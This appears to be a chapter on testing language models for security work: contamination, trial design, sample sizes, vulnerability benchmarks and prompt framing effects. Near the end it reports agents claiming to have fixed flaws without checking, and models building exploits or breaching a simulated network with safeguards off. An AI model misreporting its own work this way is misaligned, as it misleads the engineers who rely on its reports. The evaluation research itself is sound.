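Most people never run such a test. They ask a model a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. This works reasonably well with a human colleague because human abilities tend to be correlated; someone who can prove a theorem, for example, can normally add fractions.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference. Participants saw a question, learned whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, and judged whether the same person or model would get another question right. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The judgements were regular enough that software could predict from one result what people would conclude about another question. The models' actual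 results fitted those expectations less well.

When mistakes carried a heavy penalty, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. In an invented example, a weak model makes so many silly mistakes that people trust it with only 10 tasks, all of which it gets right. A strong model impresses them, so they give it 80 tasks, including some where it is unreliable, and it gets 72 right and 8 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 10, the weak model scores 10 points and the strong one scores −8.

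Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied the same habit in *Human Learning about AI*. They found that people judge a model by what is difficult for humans, so a failure on an easy task counts heavily against it and a success on a hard task counts heavily in its favour. Both conclusions can be wrong. People may trust a model too much after it succeeds on a hard task, or reject a useful one after it fails an easy question, even though it may still do well on most others.

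A later study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a correct explanation shows that a model can use an idea. Seven models, including GPT-4o, defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly about 94% of the time, but did much worse at recognising examples of the same concepts, producing new ones or editing them. Exams rely on a good definition being fair evidence that a person understands a concept, but it was weaker evidence for these models. A model that explains parameterised queries perfectly may still fail to recognise one in the Flask function.

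All three studies tested models that are now old. The most obvious lapses have since become rarer, but that doesn't necessarily make a quick impression more reliable. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations and is therefore harder to describe. If so, a user who tries a few simple questions will see nothing wrong, even if the model is weak at the judgement the job requires.

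A few successes are also weak evidence because an unreliable model can produce them by chance. A model that fails one time in ten will succeed on all five of five independent tries 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one that fails one time in five will do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

### Predicting success on a single task

A more systematic approach is to describe the task and the model in the same terms and compare them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, covering demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks, which gave each question a profile of its demands.

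The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. Models generally succeed less often as a demand rises, and the researchers defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with an ability of 3.5 for logical reasoning should answer most level 2 questions correctly and fail most level 5 questions. To predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, they trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the model's earlier successes and failures.

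For well-known models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were correct about 88% of the time. They were more accurate than predictions made directly from the text of the question, especially on kinds of task absent from the training data. They also have an advantage over an overall score, which gives the same forecast for every question. The profiles also showed that some benchmarks test more than their names suggest. One reasoning test, for example, requires a lot of specialist knowledge.

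The usefulness of 88% accuracy depends on how often the model succeeds. If it gets 80% of the questions right, a program that always predicts success is 80% accurate. A forecast of success is least helpful for plausible errors, because the wrong answers it misses are on questions that looked manageable. The Flask function would probably get modest ratings for reasoning and knowledge because the code is short and the subject is familiar, but the difficulty is that it resembles an unsafe function.

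The study also used questions with single answers. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions, and an early mistake can spoil later ones, so a rating of the whole task may miss the step that goes wrong. Each new model also needs a new profile. At present, the method is more useful for narrowing a list of candidates than for deciding whether one is good enough.

### Cases the model has not seen

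The remaining option is to test the model on the task itself, using cases whose answers are known. Such cases are easy to find in public records, but those records may also be in the model's training data, a problem researchers call training-data contamination. Memorized answers will make the model do better on the test than on new work.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of contamination in SWE-bench, the set of real software repairs described earlier. They gave models the written description of a bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the code or the list of files. The models named the right file in up to 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of these answers may be good guesses, since file names often follow the subject of the code. The 23-point difference suggests that memory also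 played a part, although file names may also be easier to guess in the benchmark's projects.

Contamination can happen without intent to cheat, because public test questions end up in the text that developers collect for training. But Hong and colleagues also note that developers sometimes train models towards a benchmark, as schools prepare pupils for a particular exam.

For vulnerability detection, a public CVE is therefore a poor test case if it was published before the model's training cutoff. The model may have been trained on the entry, the repaired code and blog posts about the attack. Private cases are best, such as flaws in a company's unpublished code. Public cases from after the cutoff are next best, but an agent with internet access can look them up, so the tester has to block searches or check the log for them. Renaming functions and variables makes memorisation less useful,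 but a model may still recognise a famous flaw by its structure.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose a company wants a model to review changes to its web application for injection flaws. The model must find where a visitor's text enters, follow it to the query, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a report with a fix. A single score for the whole job would not show which step fails. The model might find every entry point but misjudge whether the attack works, in which case the company could still use it to prepare the work for an engineer. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ splits up a much larger job in this way. It divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each.

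The company next collects past cases from its own records, which should contain confirmed flaws and alerts that its engineers investigated and dismissed. The dismissed alerts are just as valuable as the confirmed flaws because they are cases where the right answer is "nothing wrong". Without them, the trial could measure recall but not the false positive rate, and a model that reported a flaw in every function would get a perfect score.

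The safe cases should include both dangerous-looking functions, like the Flask example, and ordinary ones. The results for each kind are worth recording separately. A model might flag 30% of the dangerous-looking functions and 1% of the ordinary ones, and the combined rate would depend mainly on how many of each the company collected. To estimate precision in daily use, the company also needs to know how common each kind of function is in its own code.

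The recorded answers may be wrong, so when a model reports a flaw in a function that the company has recorded as safe, an engineer should test the claim before counting it as a false positive. The engineers who grade the answers should know the work well enough to reject a bad one, and preferably should not know which model wrote it. A model's evaluation of its own report is a poor substitute for their grading, because the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output.

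The model should have the same instructions, files and tools in the trial as it will have in use. Epoch gave its models the context a new employee would get for this reason. Changing the prompt or the scaffold can alter the results as much as changing the model, so the trial tests all three together.

The company should then write down the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to excuse a failure as unusual, or to lower the mark for a model everyone already likes. The mark should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. A company whose engineers check every report may accept many false positives but few misses. If nobody will check the reports, it needs strict limits on both.

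Models can give different answers to the same request, so each case needs several runs. A model that succeeds in 80% of its runs on a case has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs and a 99.97% chance of succeeding in at least one. If the company will run the model only once per change in daily use, the average of all the runs is the right figure, because the best of five would make the model look almost perfect.

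### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model makes no mistake in 60 independent cases. Its failure rate could still be about 5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without a failure is:

```
P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n
```

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which this chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, seeing no failures would be even less likely.

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
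n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n            (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too cautious for small trials and almost exact for large ones.

| Cases without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule applies to each kind of error separately. If 30 of the 60 cases are flawed and 30 are safe, a perfect result only shows that the false negative rate and the false positive rate are each below about 10%. That just meets the minimum AWS set for production use. The company would need about 3,000 safe functions without one false alarm to demonstrate the false positive rate of roughly 0.1% needed in the first worked example.

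One failure in 60 raises the bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%, and two failures raise it to about 10%. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing all 60 cases, so a company that requires zero failures will usually reject it. With more cases, the company can allow a few failures and still tell a good model from a bad one.

The cases must also be independent. Twelve cases with five runs each give 60 results, but if the model makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain function, the repeats add almost nothing. If all five runs always agree, the company has learned only as much as from 12 single runs, and the upper bound is 22%. Twenty functions copied from one template are not independent either. If the budget allows only 60 runs, 60 different cases give a better estimate of the failure rate than repeated runs, which are better for measuring how stable the answers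 are.

Testing many models or prompts also weakens the evidence. A model with a 5% failure rate has about a 4.6% chance of passing 60 cases without an error. If a company tests ten such models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. Testing one model with ten versions of the prompt can have the same effect. A company can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt on one set of cases and reserving a second set for the final test.

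A pass applies only to the version the company tested. According to Kan and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker safety filters than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses some tasks the filters used to block. A security team that switched versions could see its work fail in a new way. The company also has to keep adding new test cases, because some of the old ones may have become public since the last trial and entered the new model's training data.

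Repeating the trial can also turn a failure into a pass. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work.

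## Testing a model on security analysis

The trial described above tests a model for one purpose, reviewing changes to a web application for injection flaws. Companies often advertise a model as good at security analysis in general, but the term covers at least five jobs:

| Job | What the model starts with | A plausible error |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | A whole codebase | Passing over the file that contains the flaw |
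| Judging | One function | Reporting a flaw in safe code |
| Confirming | A suspected flaw | Triggering a crash that has a different cause |
| Rating severity | A real flaw | Assuming that any stranger can reach it |
| Fixing | A real flaw | Stopping the known crash but leaving its cause |

An agent can be good at fixing flaws and much worse at finding them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 920 known flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the easier setting, an agent received an input that crashed the program and the crash log, and only had to write a fix. In the harder setting, it received only the code, typically about 1,800 files and 600,000 lines, and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it, and fix it. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row below, $10.

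| Agent | Fixed a flaw when given the crash | Found a flaw and triggered it | Also fixed it | The flaw was the one on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| The same, with no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

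With the $10 limit, the agents were within about 4 points of each other at fixing flaws and 28 points apart at finding them. Most of Opus 4.6's deficit disappeared when the researchers lifted the limit, so a buyer comparing how well agents find flaws also has to compare budgets. The last column is lower because the agents often found a different flaw from the one on record. Shi and colleagues count those as successes, which is reasonable since the crashes are real, but it means the 67.9% is the chance of finding at least one flaw in a project rather than recall.

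The success rate for fixes also depends on the test. On a benchmark from the security company Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time and the security tests 19.0% of the time.

Rating severity requires facts that may not be in the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports figures collected by Echo, which sells software supply chain security. They cover 27 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found and that later received CVE entries.

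| Rated by | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent scorers and maintainers | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Mythos Preview's severity rating matched the final one for 13 of the 27 flaws, was too high for 13, and was too low for one. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a tool for running workflows, as critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's ratings 89% of the time. The gap may partly reflect the different sets of flaws they reviewed, but maintainers also know how people deploy their software, and a contractor reading the code may not.

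### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

The difference between these jobs was central to a dispute that followed the Mythos announcement in April 2026. Anthropic had described vulnerabilities that the model found and exploited by itself, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits if customers believe that such work needs the most capable one. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, using models from several developers, so it benefits if customers believe that less capable models are enough.

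In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, objected that Anthropic had blended several jobs into one. He took a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Anthropic had presented as a major success. The flaw is a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the flaw, and told them that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled the length of one field. Each model answered a single request without tools.

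All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on what happens when the code compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely, even though the prompt hinted at where to look. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but called the OpenBSD code robust.

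After publication, a reader named Chase Brower reported that GPT-OSS-20b also found a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then gave both versions of the function to seven models, mostly three times each.

| Model | Found the flaw in the vulnerable version | Called the repaired version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
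| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Altogether, the models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the vulnerable version (100% recall) and in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired one (a 68% false positive rate). A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight in Fort's original test. The models did better than that, because they identified the right cause and most of them correctly calculated the space left in the buffer. But for most of them, a report of a flaw in this function was no evidence that the flaw was still there.

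The false reports were plausible errors. The most common argument was that an attacker could send a negative length, which would pass a check for lengths that are too large. This is a real weakness in some programs, but in FreeBSD the length is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. The length is declared in another file, so a reader who saw only the function would have had trouble refuting the argument.

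Fort also tested for false alarms with the OWASP program that *ZeroFalse* discusses, in which the user's input goes into a list but never reaches the database query. He tried more than 25 models, most in May 2025. DeepSeek R1 was right in four of four runs, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three of three. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently misread which item the program took from the list, while the later Opus 4.6 got it right. GPT-OSS-20b passed this test and GPT-OSS-120b failed it, the reverse of their results on the repaired FreeBSD function.

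Fort describes the OWASP results as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models did better. His list only weakly supports this, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, and small models such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano failed. The results do support his more modest claim that no model was best at every task, though the evidence comes from very few pieces of code.

Fort's main conclusion is that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where the system is the software and expertise used to choose the code to examine and check the results. Because cheap models can detect flaws, he argues, a company can run them over everything instead of paying for an expensive model that has to guess where to look. But false alarms grow with the amount of code. At the 68% rate from his test, 10,000 safe functions would produce 6,800 false reports. Ordinary functions should be easier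 to judge than a newly repaired one, but even a 5% rate would produce 500. Fort agrees that such a model would overwhelm maintainers and says the system has to catch these errors. That may be true, but his experiments didn't include the system, so they don't measure how many errors it would catch.

### From one function to a whole file

Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what a model would achieve in a real search, because he had given it the right function. Semgrep, which makes the static analyser of the same name, objected mainly to this. Finding a flaw in a large body of code is a different task from recognising it in a function already selected.

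For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the complete file containing each flaw and asked them to find it, then repeated the test with only the relevant function. Each model had eight attempts. The table shows in how many attempts the three leading commercial models named the right function as their main finding. In the single-function test, Semgrep also checked whether they described the flaw correctly.

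| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Most of the successes on OpenBSD were partial. Opus 4.6 described all three parts of the flaw in only one attempt, and GPT-5.4 never did. Given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven attempts, but only after reporting something else. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 never made the right function its main finding when given a whole file. The other, Qwen 3.6-plus, mentioned the right function in all eight attempts on the OpenBSD file but made it the main finding in only one. Across all five models, the main finding was right in 2 of 40 attempts on the FreeBSD file and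 1 of 40 on the OpenBSD file. In at least one attempt on the OpenBSD function, DeepSeek R1 described the problem and then concluded that the code was safe.

In its summary, Semgrep says that none of the models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints. That is too strong for FreeBSD, because the three leading models identified the flaw in all 24 attempts when given the function. Semgrep and AISLE therefore got much the same result for that function and disagreed mostly about its importance. Semgrep provides better evidence than AISLE about whether models can search for flaws, although one file is far less than a codebase. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its experiment can't show how much better that model is.

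Semgrep also lists an acceptable false positive rate among the things that matter, but it did not test any repaired code. It recommends using fixed rules to select suspicious places for a model to examine. That approach is close to what Semgrep sells, and the company called the finding "not unwelcome".

Another security company, Vidoc Security, had more success with public models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Both models had only partial success on flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30. The difference from Semgrep's results suggests that the set-up around the model mattered.

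Results also depend on the type of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations for recall on one kind of access-control flaw, where a program lets a user reach somebody else's records. An older Claude model was equally precise and found 69% more of these flaws. However, the comparison was uneven because Semgrep used a language model to grade Mythos and exact matching for the others, and because Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

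Epoch AI found some reasons why assessments of Mythos Preview differed so much. Some early benchmark results came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference between strong models. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, Epoch considered the advance in building exploits real and large, but was unsure about the advance in finding vulnerabilities because spending on the search had risen at the same time.

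Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's own test on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Every attempt started from a known crash, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

### Searching complete projects

In their experiments on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, AISLE and Semgrep gave the models single functions or files. Li and colleagues compared two general coding agents, five specialised tools that use language models, and four traditional analysers on complete projects. The agents choose their own steps, while the specialised tools follow a fixed procedure and consult a model at certain steps, for example to decide which functions receive outside data.

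The researchers first tested the tools on 265 known flaws of eight kinds, 110 in C and C++ projects and 155 in Java projects. They then ran the tools on 24 projects or parts of projects in current use, including pieces of the Linux kernel. Nobody knows how many flaws those contain, so the researchers could not measure recall. Instead, they measured the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's warnings that are false (1 minus precision).

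The table shows each tool's published counts, added up across all the flaw types that tool supports. The specialised tools and Codex all used GPT-5.4.

| Tool | Known flaws found | False discovery rate, current projects | Average model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General agents** | | | |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 79% | $9.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 20% | $5.38 |
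| **Specialised tools** | | | |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 (66%) | 96% | $12.99 |
| IRIS | 33 of 105 (31%) | 79% | $2.02 |
| LLMDFA | 1 of 39 (3%) | 100% | $58.29 |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 (2%) | 95% | $85.15 |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | 96% | $2.36 |
| **Traditional analysers** | | | |
| SpotBugs | 23 of 155 (15%) | 86% | none |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 85% | none |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 (3%) | 93% | none |
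| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | 86% | none |

Claude Code found more of the known flaws, but Codex was much more reliable on the current projects, where 35 of its 44 warnings were real flaws, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77 against $2.93) but more per real flaw (about $8.30 against $3.70), not counting time spent on the false warnings. Codex took more steps per warning, about 32 against 21, which the researchers think helps explain its lower false discovery rate.

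Checking thousands of warnings by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had Codex label 6,442 of them as true or false. This meant Codex was judging its own warnings and those of the other tools, and models tend to favour their own output. The researchers checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% of them correct. They planned to check up to five warnings labelled true and five labelled false for each tool on each project. Codex gave so few warnings that this should have covered all of them, which makes a large bias in its favour less likely.

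These results partly support AISLE's claim about systems. With the same model, Codex found 66 of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while RepoAudit found two. But Codex is a general agent, and most of the specialised pipelines did badly. Li and colleagues think the pipelines' rigid procedures prevented a strong model from using its abilities. Replacing an older model with GPT-5.4 barely changed how many flaws the specialised tools found, though it usually made them more precise.

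Many misses occurred because large projects often use their own functions for reserving and releasing memory. A tool that doesn't recognise these functions can't detect when a program fails to release memory. The researchers therefore gave four tools a list of the functions and repeated the search for 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
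| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

Both agents missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they overlooked the project's own function for allocating memory. The flaws the agents missed were generally in larger files. This fits Semgrep's finding that models do worse with a whole file than with a single function.

Some specialised tools were also slow and expensive. With an older Claude model, RepoAudit cost $1,247.66 on one project, and LLMDFA once ran for more than three days. The two agents averaged about 15 minutes per project.

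### Why the false alarms occurred

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false positives from all the tools. Two researchers first spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand to define the categories. Codex then labelled the rest, and about 88% of the 425 labels checked were correct. The next table gives the results for all tools and for Claude Code alone.

| Cause | All tools | Claude Code |
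|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmless place in the code as dangerous | 3,734 (63%) | 43 (42%) |
| Not following the program into other functions or files | 861 (15%) | 20 (19%) |
| Overlooking a safeguard, such as a check or a clean-up step | 543 (9%) | 19 (18%) |
| Following a path that the program's structure rules out | 401 (7%) | 15 (15%) |
| Ignoring conditions that make a path impossible | 247 (4%) | 3 (3%) |
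| Other | 110 (2%) | 3 (3%) |

The 63% partly reflects the method. The researchers assigned each warning only one cause, and they checked for a misjudged place in the code before considering other causes. The older version of IRIS, with GPT-4, also produced almost a third of all the false positives, and 88% of those were attributed to a misjudged place in the code. Without that version, the share falls to about 52%. Codex produced only nine false positives, too few for a meaningful breakdown.

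More than a third of Claude Code's false positives came from not following the program far enough or from overlooking a safeguard. In one case, it reported a memory leak because a function could return early without releasing some memory, but the function's caller released that memory afterwards. Someone who read only the first function would probably have believed the report.

A model analyzing the text editor Vim found two functions with the same name, each written for a different operating system. It concluded that the program called first one and then the other, which is impossible because no single build of Vim contains both.

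Traditional analysers made similar mistakes on a larger scale. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings that a single multimedia project, GPAC, might use a null pointer. In 4,827 of these cases, the project's functions guarantee that the pointer isn't null.

### Benchmark scores in late 2026

Confirming a flaw is the job that benchmarks cover best, because a program can check the result. In CyberGym, an agent receives vulnerable code and a description of its known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber passed 85.6% of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet*.

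A pass doesn't prove that the agent triggered the right flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a task based on HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text. The model GLM-5.3 wrote an input that crashed a different part of the library from the one with the recorded flaw. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix that part too.

Ding and Wu examined all 1,507 tasks and found contradictory material in 338, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the recorded crash. They then reviewed a complete run by GLM-5.3, which had passed 85.3% of the tasks. Of its 1,286 passes, 89 used an input that triggered another flaw, and ten had too little evidence to decide. Excluding these 99 passes lowers the score to 78.8%. Even among passes on tasks with no contradictions, 3.7% involved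 the wrong flaw.

The scoring can also reject correct answers. GLM-5.3 wrote 149 inputs that received no credit because they crashed both versions, but 20 of them triggered the intended flaw in the vulnerable version. A language model made many of these judgements, which Ding and Wu say still need independent validation. An engineer who uses the same test to confirm a report could also accept a false one because its input triggers some other real flaw.

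Newer benchmarks test more than whether a model can trigger a crash. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI reports that in September 2026, with its production safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% and 30.3%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, which includes finding vulnerabilities as well as triggering them.

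The same article reports that Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026. Astra may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Shi and colleagues checked their own benchmark for signs of memorisation. Claude Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 19.4% of tasks based on vulnerabilities published before its training cutoff and in 18.8% of tasks based on later ones. GPT-5.2 did so in 21.7% and 13.0%, a larger difference but one that could still be due to chance.

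The most demanding recent test used a complete simulated company network. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design and planted no route into it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result is still strong evidence that the model can find and confirm weaknesses by itself. But the model could succeed here even with a high false positive rate, because an attacker can try many routes that fail and needs only one that works.

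None of these scores is a false positive rate. Every CyberGym task contains a real flaw, so a model has no safe code to flag by mistake. AWS's benchmark does include safe functions, but it only tests whether a model can judge short pieces of code. The scores also don't distinguish between an agent that fails and admits it and one that fails but claims success. Shi and colleagues read 200 records of Opus 4.5 at work and found failed attempts in which the agent claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking.

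A test also doesn't measure recall if the agent only has to find one flaw. Precision is easier to estimate than recall, as long as people check a random sample of reports.

Schneier and Lie had raised a question about Mythos Preview's false alarms, which Help Net Security partly answers. By late May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. But Echo thinks the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample, and the best ones may have been reviewed first. The precision across all the candidates would be 7.5% if all the unreviewed ones were false and 99% if they were all real.

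## How a leading request changes the verdict

The tests described so far each used a fixed request, but an engineer can ask about the same code in many ways. A request about the Flask function might mention that a scanner flagged it or that a senior colleague wrote it. Neither fact affects whether a visitor can inject SQL, so neither should affect the answer. Framing is the wording or context around the code. Researchers measure its effect by changing only the framing and counting how many verdicts change.

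In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a request changes eight models' verdicts on code. They used 435 flawed C and C++ functions, each paired with a safe counterpart, and 2,212 flawed Java and Python samples. In the neutral request, they asked the model to review the code and say whether it was safe or vulnerable. The other requests each contained one of six cues, in either a reassuring or an alarming version.

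| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's record on efficiency | Long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes | First-time contributor with a rejected change elsewhere |
| Stakes | Clearing safe code prevents delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a breach |
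| Task | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify violations of the guidelines |
| Explicit earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code "safe" | It marked the code "vulnerable" |
| Implied earlier verdict | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

They measured the effect of each cue with two differences:

```
Recall gap         = recall (alarming) − recall (reassuring)
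False-positive gap = false positive rate (alarming) − false positive rate (reassuring)
```

A positive recall gap means the model reports more of the real flaws when the request is alarming. The next table gives the recall gap first and then the other gap, both in percentage points, for three of the cues on the C and C++ functions.

| Model | Author's security background | Stakes | Explicit earlier verdict |
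|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 / +12.6 | +36.3 / +30.6 | +9.2 / +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 / +16.1 | +19.8 / +23.1 | +25.4 / +20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 / +23.5 | +25.5 / +29.9 | +27.7 / +24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 / +25.1 | +29.7 / +27.3 | −9.4 / −13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
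| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |

Across all six cues and three sets of code, 133 of the 144 recall gaps were statistically significant.

### More reports, but no better judgement

The two numbers in each cell are nearly always close. Across all models and cues, an extra point of recall came with an extra 0.99 points of false positive rate.

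Llama 3.3's reaction to the author's record on efficiency is the most extreme case. When the request named the long-time contributor, the model flagged about 171 of the 435 flawed functions and 153 of the 435 safe ones. When it named the first-time contributor, the model flagged about 371 flawed functions and 347 safe ones. The change added about 200 correct reports and 194 false alarms, and precision fell from 53% to 52%.

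We can picture a model as giving each function a suspicion score and reporting every function above a threshold. An alarming request lowers the threshold, so the model reports more functions, both flawed and safe. A better model would more reliably score flawed functions above safe ones, but none of the cues had much effect on that reliability.

A lower threshold for reporting flaws does more harm in ordinary code, where flaws are rare. Among 1,000 functions of which 10 are flawed, a phrase that added 20 percentage points to both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate would lead the model to find two more flaws and raise 198 more false alarms.

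In some of the extra detections, the model names the wrong flaw. GPT-5.2 reported flaws in nine flawed functions when told that a security expert wrote them, after calling the same functions safe under the neutral request and when told that a junior developer wrote them. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two, and was wrong about five. One function assumed that the names in a file were all different, so a file with duplicates would crash the program. GPT-5.2 missed this and reported a possible dangling pointer, a reference to memory that the program has already released. There was no such pointer, but the report still counts as a success in the recall figure.

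Counting verdicts can also miss changes in the details of a model's answer. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) found that harmlessly rewording the prompt could change the type of flaw a model reported, or the lines it flagged, for the same code. Two prompts could get similar scores while giving an engineer different things to check.

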